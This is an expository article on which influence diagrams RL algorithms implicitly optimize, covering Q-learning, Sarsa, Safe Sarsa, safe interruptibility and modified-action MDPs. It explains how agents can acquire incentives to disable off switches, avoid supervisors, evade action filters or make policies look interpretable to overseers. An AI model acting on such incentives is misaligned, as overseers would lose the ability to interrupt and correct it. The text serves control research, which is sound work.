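# Which influence diagram a reinforcement learning algorithm implicitly optimizes

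## Learning rules, value estimates and influence diagrams

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the setting that textbooks treat, the standard algorithms all learn optimal behaviour, given enough experience.

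Two algorithms that learn the same behaviour in one setting can learn different behaviour when a human supervisor can override some of the agent's actions, or when the agent has some influence over the program that computes its reward. For example, one may learn to disable an off switch that the other leaves alone. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain such differences by the objective that each learning rule satisfies in the limit. Efficient learning rules rely on assumptions about cause and effect, and they converge to behaviour that is optimal in a world where those assumptions hold. An influence diagram, a graph of causes, choices and payoffs, shows these assumptions, and a missing arrow may mean that the agent has no reason to tamper.

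### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At time $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$ and takes action $A_t$. The reward $R_{t+1}$ and the next state $S_{t+1}$ then arrive together. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

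Given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier history. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this "Markov property" as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The transition probabilities also stay the same from one time step to the next.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come,

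$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth reward from now has a weight of $\gamma^9 \approx 0.39$. The learning rules below depend on the recursive form of the return, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The optimal action value $q_*(s,a)$ is the highest that any policy achieves. An agent that knew $q_*$ could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Such a policy is called greedy.

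By convention, Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A real agent, however, may act in the same world as the computer that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can reach that computer or the people who update it.

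### Two update rules that differ in one term

Q-learning and Sarsa are two of the oldest algorithms in the field. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated action values and correct one entry after each step. Q-learning makes this correction:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\,]$$

Sarsa makes this one:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t,A_t)\,]$$

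The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the entry moves. It moves towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of some action in the next state. The choice of that next action is the whole difference between the two rules. Q-learning puts in the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa puts in the action that the agent does take next. (Its name spells out the data it needs: state, action, reward, state, action.)

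Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state offers two actions with estimated values 10 and 0. The agent picks the better action 90% of the time. Q-learning's target is always $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Sarsa's target is 10 when the agent picks the better action and 1 when it picks the worse one, so it averages 9.1. Sometimes choosing the worse action therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

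Both rules bootstrap, which means they update a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess". Monte Carlo methods instead wait until an episode ends and average the returns that followed each state. Sutton and Barto give an example in which the two methods reach different estimates from the same data. A learner sees eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end at once, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Both methods estimate the value of B as 3/4. For A, the Monte Carlo estimate is 0, because the single visit to A led to a return of 0. The bootstrapped estimate, after repeated passes over the same data, is 3/4, because A led to B and the estimated value of B is 3/4.

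Sutton and Barto expect 3/4 to predict future data better if the process is Markov. A value of 3/4 for A makes sense only if what happens after B does not depend on how the learner got there. If arriving from A makes B worse in a way the state does not record, the bootstrapped estimate will stay wrong however much data the learner collects. Bootstrapping needs less data because it assumes the process is Markov, but nothing in the update checks that assumption.

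The next-action term also separates on-policy from off-policy learning. On-policy methods such as Sarsa estimate the value of the policy the agent follows, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of a different policy. Q-learning's target uses the greedy policy's next action, but the agent usually explores by sometimes trying actions that look inferior.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa with a grid task in which the agent walks along a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms take a random action on a tenth of their steps. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, right along the edge, but its random actions sometimes take the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward per episode during training.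 If exploration gradually falls to zero, both end up with the shortest route.

A third rule, Expected Sarsa, shows how the other two are related. Its target contains the average value of the next actions, weighted by their probabilities under some policy. If that policy is greedy, the average equals the maximum and the rule is identical to Q-learning.

Q-learning's table converges to $q_*$ as long as the agent keeps updating every state–action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Sarsa's table does too if its policy also becomes greedy in the limit. Langlois and Everitt prove a more general result in which an arbitrary selection rule can choose the next action, $A'$. If the selection rule converges and a table consistent with it exists, the estimates converge to that table, so the choice of rule determines what the algorithm computes.

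### Influence diagrams

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people analyse their own decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three types of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximize, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the value at the tail of the arrow when it decides.

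*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node with arrows to fitness and to the step count on a fitness tracker. The recommendation also has an arrow to fitness. The only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation, so the system cannot observe physical activity directly.

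The graph alone shows only which variables may depend on which. A full decision problem also specifies a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The agent supplies the distributions for decision nodes by choosing a policy, which may depend only on the variables that information links connect to the decision. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

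An MDP with two decisions looks like this as a list of arrows, following Everitt, Hutter and colleagues:

- $S_1 \to A_1$ and $S_2 \to A_2$, the information links;
- $S_1 \to S_2$ and $A_1 \to S_2$;
- $S_2 \to S_3$ and $A_2 \to S_3$;
- $S_1 \to R_1$, $S_2 \to R_2$ and $S_3 \to R_3$.

The actions are decisions, the rewards are utilities, and the states are chance nodes. A discount factor scales the later utilities. No arrow runs directly from $S_1$ to $S_3$, which is the Markov property. There is also no arrow directly from $A_1$ to $R_2$, so the first action can affect that reward only by changing the state. The reward function is not a node, so the diagram cannot show any influence on it.

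If the agent does not know the reward function, the diagram gains a chance node for the unknown parameters, with arrows to all three rewards but not to either action. It also gains information links into $A_2$ from the earlier state, action and rewards, because these are now evidence about the parameters.

Much of the theory covers diagrams with a single decision, but an MDP has many. We can fix this by treating the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. In the new diagram, a decision node $\Pi$ has arrows to $A_1$ and $A_2$, which become chance nodes, and each action still depends on its state. This diagram can also represent influences that the first one cannot, such as a supervisor who reads the policy before letting the agent act.

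The policy node can make a diagram easy to misread. Langlois and Everitt draw an information link into it from the scheme by which a supervisor overrides actions. They mean that the learned policy can vary with the scheme, even if the agent never observes the scheme directly. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later paper on how to identify agents in causal models, warns that readers could think the link means the agent sees the override before each decision. That paper includes only the individual decisions in its own diagrams and puts the rules behind them in a separate graph.

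### The path rule

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. Because both conditions are causal, influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path in the diagram from a decision to a utility.

In the two-decision MDP, $S_2$ is on such a path ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$), and so is $S_3$. The initial state $S_1$ strongly affects how well the agent can do, but no arrow leads from an action to it, so the agent cannot have an instrumental goal to change it.

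*Agent Incentives* formalizes the rule for single-decision diagrams. Its definition considers what would happen under an optimal policy if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision, while the effects of the original decision that don't go through $X$ stayed the same. If expected utility would change for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The path is necessary because a different decision can't change $X$ without a path from the decision to $X$, and a change in $X$ can't affect total utility without a path from $X$ to a utility. They prove the converse by constructing, for any diagram with such a path, a set of probabilities under which the incentive exists.

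A diagram that admits an instrumental goal shows only that the agent may have that goal, whereas a missing path rules the goal out whatever the probabilities are. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ allows $Y$ to depend on $X$ but does not require it to. For example, a reward can be the same in every state even if the diagram has an arrow from state to reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that instrumental goals are absent. Diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is, which may be what a designer most wants to know.

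A designer can apply the rule to a recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts shift the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. This completes a path from posts through opinions to clicks, so the system may gain by making its users more predictable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinions, but it has no arrow from the changed opinions to the utility.

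The same diagram shows that the remedy does not prevent the posts from changing people's minds as a side effect. The remedy also fails if the causal assumptions are wrong, for instance if the prediction model has learned from clicks by users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted.

### The diagram an algorithm optimizes

So far the diagram has described the environment. Langlois and Everitt instead use it to describe "the causal structure being optimized by a learning algorithm", which they allow to differ from the structure that produced the training data. An algorithm optimizes an influence diagram if the policy it converges to is optimal for the decision problem the diagram describes, whether or not that problem matches the agent's real situation.

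The definition needs some care because a single policy is optimal for many problems. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal. An informative result must specify a procedure for turning any environment in a given class into a decision problem, then show that the algorithm's final policy is always optimal for the resulting problem. Langlois and Everitt's proofs have this form. They hold for every finite MDP and every scheme for modifying the agent's actions, so the diagrams describe how a learning rule behaves in general, not just how one trained agent behaves.

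The definition also concerns the limit of learning, so an agent that has not converged, or has never tried some of its actions, may behave in ways the diagram does not predict. The convergence proofs cover tables of values but not large neural networks. Some learning rules may not converge, or may converge to a limit that solves no single decision problem.

A Q-learning agent has a table and an update rule but no model of causes, so it does not store the diagram. Its assumptions are in the target of the update rule. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) says that the update effectively assumes that the agent will take the best action next and that nothing will interfere with it.

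With this definition, the path rule applies to learning algorithms. If the diagram that an algorithm optimizes has no path from the policy through an off switch to a reward, the learned policy has no instrumental goal to disable the switch, even if being switched off would in reality deprive the agent of a great deal of reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could make agents easier to control by deliberately blinding them to certain properties of their environment.

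In an ordinary MDP none of this shows, because the common objectives lead to the same policies. One objective is to search among policies directly for the highest expected return. Another, behind Q-learning, is to solve the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and then to act greedily on the solution. The objective behind Sarsa is to find a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, which satisfy

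$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

If $\pi$ is greedy with respect to $Q$, the average over its next action equals the maximum, so the second equation becomes the first. The first equation has only one solution, $q_*$, and a policy that is greedy with respect to $q_*$ has the highest expected return from every state. Conversely, if a policy is not greedy with respect to its own values, a better policy exists, by the policy improvement theorem. Maximizing expected return therefore leads to the same policies, except that they may differ in states the agent never reaches.

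This argument depends on several properties of the MDP. The action $a'$ in the formula must be the action that the environment receives. The next state and the reward must depend only on the present state and action, not on the policy as a whole, and the reward function must stay fixed. If any of these conditions fails, both algorithms still run and their tables may still converge, but the equations no longer describe the return that the agent gets. The direct search doesn't rely on these properties. It compares whole policies by the total reward they bring in, so its comparisons still reflect the real environment.

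The cliff walk is a mild example. Suppose the agent never stops exploring, so a tenth of its steps stay random. Q-learning still converges to $q_*$, and its greedy policy still follows the edge. That policy is optimal for a diagram in which the agent always takes the action it chooses, but because some of its steps are random, the agent would earn more on the safer route.

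## Interrupted agents and the on-policy versus off-policy explanation

The cliff walk shows how noise in an agent's actions can affect one learning rule but not another. If a tenth of the steps are random, with all four moves equally likely, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a fall. A fall gives a reward of −100 instead of the usual −1, so this risk lowers the expected reward by about 2.5 per step. Walking one row further from the cliff takes two extra steps, which lower the total reward by 2. Sarsa's target uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates for the edge include the falls and drop below those for the detour. Q-learning's target uses the best next action, which is never a step off the cliff, so falls don't change its estimates for walking along the edge.

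A designer can reduce exploration noise to zero. Human supervisors also change an agent's actions, but they usually want to keep the power to do so. If an agent's estimates include the reward it loses when they intervene, it may learn to avoid their interventions.

### Interruptions as substituted actions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human has to shut it down and carry it indoors. The human doesn't mean to change the task, but the shutdowns reduce the reward for working outside, so the robot has more reason to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if it would never be shut down again.

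Their proposal is to change the agent's actions and leave its observations alone. During an interruption the agent follows a separate interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, which might tell it to stop or to back away from a ledge. In the data it then looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. In an MDP, the policy that the agent actually follows is

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

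Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, and $I(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that specifies when to interrupt, for example when an operator has sent a stop signal. The factor $\theta_t$ caps the probability of an interruption at time $t$. The product $\theta_t I(s)$ is the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once the operator has sent the signal, not the probability that the operator sends it.

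A designer can make any policy interruptible by applying this formula to it, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that doing so may change what the agent learns.

### Safe interruptibility

Suppose that the interrupted agent has produced a history $h_t$ and that all interruptions now stop. Let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the expected return from following the agent's own policy from then on, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ the return from following an optimal policy. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that

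$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average of this difference over time has to go to zero. Either way, interruptions may bias the agent early on, but the bias must eventually disappear.

Maximizing reward under interruptions does not meet this requirement. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state environment and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to take $b$. Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is best, with a value of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the value of that policy falls below $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.75$, while staying in state 1 has a value of $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. The policy that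 maximizes reward therefore never enters state 2, where an operator can interrupt the agent.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions:

- The MDP is finite, and the agent can reach every state from every other state.
- Rewards are bounded, and the step sizes shrink at the usual rate.
- The agent's own policy becomes greedy in the limit.
- The interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.
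- The cap $\theta_t$ rises to 1.

The last two conditions are in tension. If an operator always interrupted the agent in some state, the agent would never try its other actions there and could not learn their values. The cap must therefore rise slowly. One workable schedule sets the exploration rate to $c/\log t$ and the cap to $1 - c'/\log t$, with both constants greater than 0 and at most 1. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, the agent would still disregard about 7% of stop signals at its millionth step, which is a serious practical drawback for an emergency stop. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison express reservations about this dependence on a slow schedule in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster one could work.

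With enough exploration, the Q-learning table converges to $q_*$ whichever policy produced the data, and the agent's own policy becomes greedy with respect to $q_*$. In the two-state example, the learned values in state 1 are $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, so the greedy policy chooses $a$ even if interruptions in state 2 are frequent.

Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weaker sense. Its next action may come from the interruption policy, so its table converges to the solution of

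$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^{\text{INT}}}[Q(s',a')] + (1-\theta I(s'))\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The first term inside the brackets makes the estimates account for reward lost to interruptions. In the two-state example, as $\theta$ approaches 1, the next action in state 2 is almost always the forced $b$. That action gives zero reward, and the value of whatever follows is at most 2. Sarsa's value for $a$ in state 1 is therefore at most $1 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.5 \times 2) = 1.5$ in the limit. The value of $b$ is 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

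Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change, drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy even when an interruption makes the agent do something else. This removes the interruption term from the equation, so the table converges to $q_*$ and the resulting algorithm, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning. Safe Sarsa still learns from the forced steps, because it updates the table entry for each action the agent actually took. Orseau and Armstrong warn that the simpler approach of deleting those steps from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

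They also prove the weaker property for an idealized agent that no computer could run. This agent goes through a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments and, apart from some random exploration, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a highly intelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The agent has the property because its models predict what follows from each action, including forced ones, and contain no interruptions. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can have the property as easily.

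### Convergence without incentives

Safe interruptibility concerns the policy an agent converges to, not its incentives, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still disable its off switch without having an incentive to do so. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, and one crosses a button that disables the off switch. If no more interruptions are coming, both routes are optimal, so an agent that always crosses the button satisfies the definition. If the route over the button is one step shorter, the definition even requires the agent to take it. In both cases, the agent disables the switch only because the button is on its route.

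An agent that picks all its actions at random has no incentive to avoid interruptions, but it fails the definition because its policy never becomes optimal. The definition also doesn't limit what happens before convergence, so an agent could spend a long time avoiding its supervisor and still satisfy it.

The definition requires the wrong behaviour for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that somebody stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its owner would want it to prepare, perhaps by putting down whatever it is carrying, but a robot that acts as if no interruption will come again has no reason to. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

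Langlois and Everitt instead analyze incentives by asking whether avoiding the interruption would help the agent get reward in the decision problem that its algorithm optimizes. They use this analysis to distinguish between ways that algorithms adapt to changes in their actions.

### Corrective rewards

Safe Sarsa changes the learning rule, but a designer can get the same effect by paying the agent for what an interruption costs it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, develop this idea for any planned change to an agent's policy or reward function. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a corrective reward

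$$C = W(\pi, R) - W(\pi', R'),$$

where $W$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward. The first term uses the old policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, and the second uses the new ones. The payment makes up for anything the agent expects to lose through the change and takes away anything it expects to gain, so the agent has no reason to prepare for the change in advance.

Their running example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who have wristbands. A robot that maximizes the sum of both rewards gives everyone a wristband, so that it can serve more drinks. With a corrective reward between the two jobs, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to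 preserve it. They suggest returning slightly less than the full gain, which would give the agent a small reason to leave the correction in place.

An interruption changes the policy but not the reward function. For a learner with a table, Armstrong and O'Rourke take $W$ to be the new value of the entry that the learner is updating. In Q-learning this is

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)].$$

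The policy appears nowhere in this expression, so $W$ is the same with and without the interruption, and $C = 0$.

In Sarsa the next action does depend on the policy. Write $a_\pi$ for the action that the agent's own policy would have taken in $S_{t+1}$, and $a_{\text{INT}}$ for the action that the interruption imposes. The two versions of $W$ differ only in that action, and subtracting one from the other gives

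$$C = \alpha\gamma\,[\,Q(S_{t+1},a_\pi) - Q(S_{t+1},a_{\text{INT}})\,].$$

Adding $C$ to the interrupted update replaces the $a_{\text{INT}}$ term with the $a_\pi$ term, which gives the Safe Sarsa update.

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent's own next action has an estimated value of 10, and the imposed action has an estimated value of 0. Ordinary Sarsa would have moved the entry towards a target of 10, but the interruption lowers the target to 1. This leaves the entry $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ too low, and the correction of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (10 - 0) = 0.9$ cancels the error.

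The size of the correction measures how much an interruption distorts a single update. It depends only on the next-action term, which also makes Sarsa sensitive to noise in the cliff walk.

### The on-policy and off-policy explanation

Since Q-learning is the standard off-policy algorithm and Sarsa the standard on-policy one, this distinction is a natural explanation for the difference. Orseau and Armstrong write of a "dichotomy" between the two classes, and their proofs rely on an off-policy method's ability to learn the optimal policy while following another one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduces a suite of small test environments for safety problems, gives a general explanation: off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible because they do not depend on which policy generates their data. According to the paper, on-policy algorithms, such as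 Sarsa and policy gradient methods, are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so. Langlois and Everitt later treated this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

The hypothesis predicts an algorithm's behavior solely from whether it is on-policy or off-policy. If an agent can disable its off switch by taking a detour, an on-policy algorithm should learn to take the detour whenever interruptions reduce its return more than the extra steps do. An off-policy algorithm should leave the switch alone.

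When the agent can damage itself, the hypothesis predicts that on-policy algorithms will do better than off-policy ones, the reverse of its prediction for interruption. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent heading for a gold coin can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, but drinking makes it act at random most of the time. An off-policy algorithm learns the best policy "if it could be followed", so it values the drink as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold, and should therefore drink. An on-policy algorithm should include the random behaviour in its estimates and avoid the flask. If the hypothesis is right, the property that makes Q-learning easy to interrupt also makes it ignore damage to its own control, while Sarsa would account for that damage but be harder to interrupt.

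Algorithms that mix the two kinds of learning should fall in between. Rainbow, the deep-learning descendant of Q-learning that Leike and colleagues tested, normally adds up the rewards from several steps before adding an estimate. Those rewards depend on what the agent did, so they bring some of the noise into the target. With three such steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues reduced the number to one to keep the comparison clean, and the results of their main experiments then matched the hypothesis's prediction.

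The off-switch result also depended on an implementation detail that is not part of the hypothesis. When an interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Q-learning would have treated the effects of the interruption as ordinary consequences of moving left. An off-policy algorithm therefore ignores interruptions only if its data contain the executed action.

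Safe Sarsa is harder to classify. On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, but an interrupted agent specifies one policy while another governs its executed actions. Safe Sarsa is on-policy with respect to the specified policy and off-policy with respect to the executed one. Langlois and Everitt count this kind of Sarsa as on-policy, and they reject the hypothesis because this Sarsa converges to the same behaviour as Q-learning.

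## Three objectives for a learner whose actions are overridden

Safe Sarsa differs from ordinary Sarsa only in that its target takes the next action from the agent's own policy instead of from what the agent actually did. Langlois and Everitt study this choice for any process, such as an operator's interruption, that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. They work out which decision problem each common learning objective solves, and use this to derive which overrides an agent has a reason to avoid.

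### The modified-action MDP

In an ordinary MDP, the environment receives whatever action the policy picks. A modified-action MDP (MAMDP) adds one component, an action selection function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The other components form an ordinary MDP, the underlying MDP. If $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$ in every state, the agent always executes what it chooses and the two models coincide.

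The virtual policy is the policy $\pi$ that the agent specifies. The empirical policy is the distribution of actions that the agent executes, $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. The agent can change the empirical policy only by changing the virtual one, and the environment responds only to executed actions. A virtual policy is optimal for the MAMDP if no other virtual policy has a higher expected return when $P_A$ modifies the actions.

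The interruption scheme of Orseau and Armstrong is a special case, in which $P_A$ mixes the agent's policy with a fixed interruption policy. Another special case is a hard constraint. If $C(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$, then

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in C(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

for permitted actions, and zero for the others. Suppose a policy picks a forbidden action 60% of the time and each of two permitted actions 20% of the time. The agent then executes each permitted action half the time.

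The function takes the whole policy as its input, so an override in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. If the policy is a neural network, $P_A$ can represent a supervisor who examines the network's internal activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look harmless. Langlois and Everitt also use the same mathematics for other changes, whether deliberate or accidental, including exploration noise, faulty actuators, physical damage, and errors from compressing a policy to fit limited hardware.

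Consider a robot at the entrance to a corridor with a goal at the far end. It can enter at once, for a reward of 0, or first press a button, for a reward of −1. Inside the corridor it has two actions. Forward takes it to the goal, for a reward of 10, and Stop ends the episode with a reward of 0. A supervisor watches the corridor and turns Forward into Stop half the time. In the watched corridor, then,

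$$P_A(\text{Stop} \mid \pi, s) = \pi(\text{Stop} \mid s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(\text{Forward} \mid s).$$

Pressing the button removes the override, and the state includes whether the robot has pressed it. Rewards are not discounted. Whether the robot should press the button depends on which of the learning objectives below is used.

### Two ways around an override

To find out whether an algorithm responds to overrides, Langlois and Everitt treat the override scheme as a variable in the influence diagram. The decision problem is then to find the best policy for each possible scheme.

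The diagram for the first two steps of a MAMDP has these arrows:

- $P_A \to \Pi$, the information link into the choice of policy;
- $\Pi \to A_0$ and $\Pi \to A_1$;
- $P_A \to A_0$ and $P_A \to A_1$;
- $S_0 \to A_0$ and $S_1 \to A_1$;
- $S_0 \to S_1$ and $A_0 \to S_1$;
- $S_0 \to R_0$, $A_0 \to R_0$, $S_1 \to R_1$ and $A_1 \to R_1$.

Each reward here is numbered by the step in which the learner receives it and may depend directly on the action. The actions are chance nodes because the policy and the override jointly determine them.

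An agent that loses reward to overrides can steer the environment towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call an algorithm's preference for such policies an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also choose its policy or present action to avoid triggering the override. It might avoid an action that a filter would block, or its policy might come to look interpretable to an overseer when it isn't. A preference for avoiding overrides in this way is an adversarial policy incentive. An agent that works around its own faulty motor has the same incentives, so "adversarial" doesn't imply hostility.

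Both definitions build on the response incentive, which Everitt and colleagues introduce in *Agent Incentives*. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ to a different value would change the decision in at least one possible circumstance. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. This requires a path from $X$ to the decision, and the information that arrives along the path must be useful.

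They illustrate the two requirements with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. An optimal predictor may therefore respond to race without observing it. The predictor does observe gender, but gender carries no information about grades here, so the predictor doesn't need it.

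The graphical test first deletes every information link that cannot help the agent. A link from $X$ cannot help if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, $X$ is independent of every utility the decision can affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after these deletions.

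In the MAMDP diagram, the only link into the decision is $P_A \to \Pi$. This link remains if $P_A$ still affects some reward once the policy is fixed, which requires a directed path from $P_A$ to a reward that does not pass through $\Pi$. Langlois and Everitt call this the information path. The control path goes from $P_A$ through $\Pi$ to the same reward. The agent responds to the override because it gains from controlling the node where the two paths meet, and the position of that node determines the type of incentive.

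For a policy incentive, the control path and the information path meet before the control path reaches a state. For example, the control path $P_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to R_0$ and the information path $P_A \to A_0 \to R_0$ meet at $A_0$, the action that the supervisor is about to override. For a state incentive, the paths meet at a state or later. For example, the control path $P_A \to \Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to R_1$ and the information path $P_A \to A_1 \to R_1$ meet at $A_1$, after the control path passes through $S_1$. A robot that presses the button uses this second control path, because its first action changes the state, and the new state changes what the override does to its next action.

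### Maximizing total reward

The most direct objective is to search for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \Pi = \pi\Big].$$

Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and other forms of black-box policy search have this objective. They compare only total rewards, so they work without recording which actions the agent executed, or even assuming that the environment has states.

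The total already reflects whatever the override did. A policy satisfies this objective in a MAMDP if and only if it is optimal for that MAMDP, because the objective and the definition of optimality are the same formula. The objective optimizes the full diagram above, which admits both adversarial incentives.

In the corridor, a robot that enters at once and chooses Forward reaches the goal half the time, so it earns 5 on average. If it presses the button first, it earns $-1 + 10 = 9$, so black-box search selects a policy that presses the button. If the supervisor overrides Forward with probability $p$ and pressing the button reduces the reward by $c$, pressing is better whenever $10p > c$. With $c = 1$, this means any override rate above 10%.

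The result describes the objective's solution, which a particular search may fail to find. Local search can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves. Black-box search also tends to need far more experience than methods that exploit the structure of the MDP, and Langlois and Everitt give this as the reason direct reward maximization is relatively rare in reinforcement learning.

### Bellman optimality

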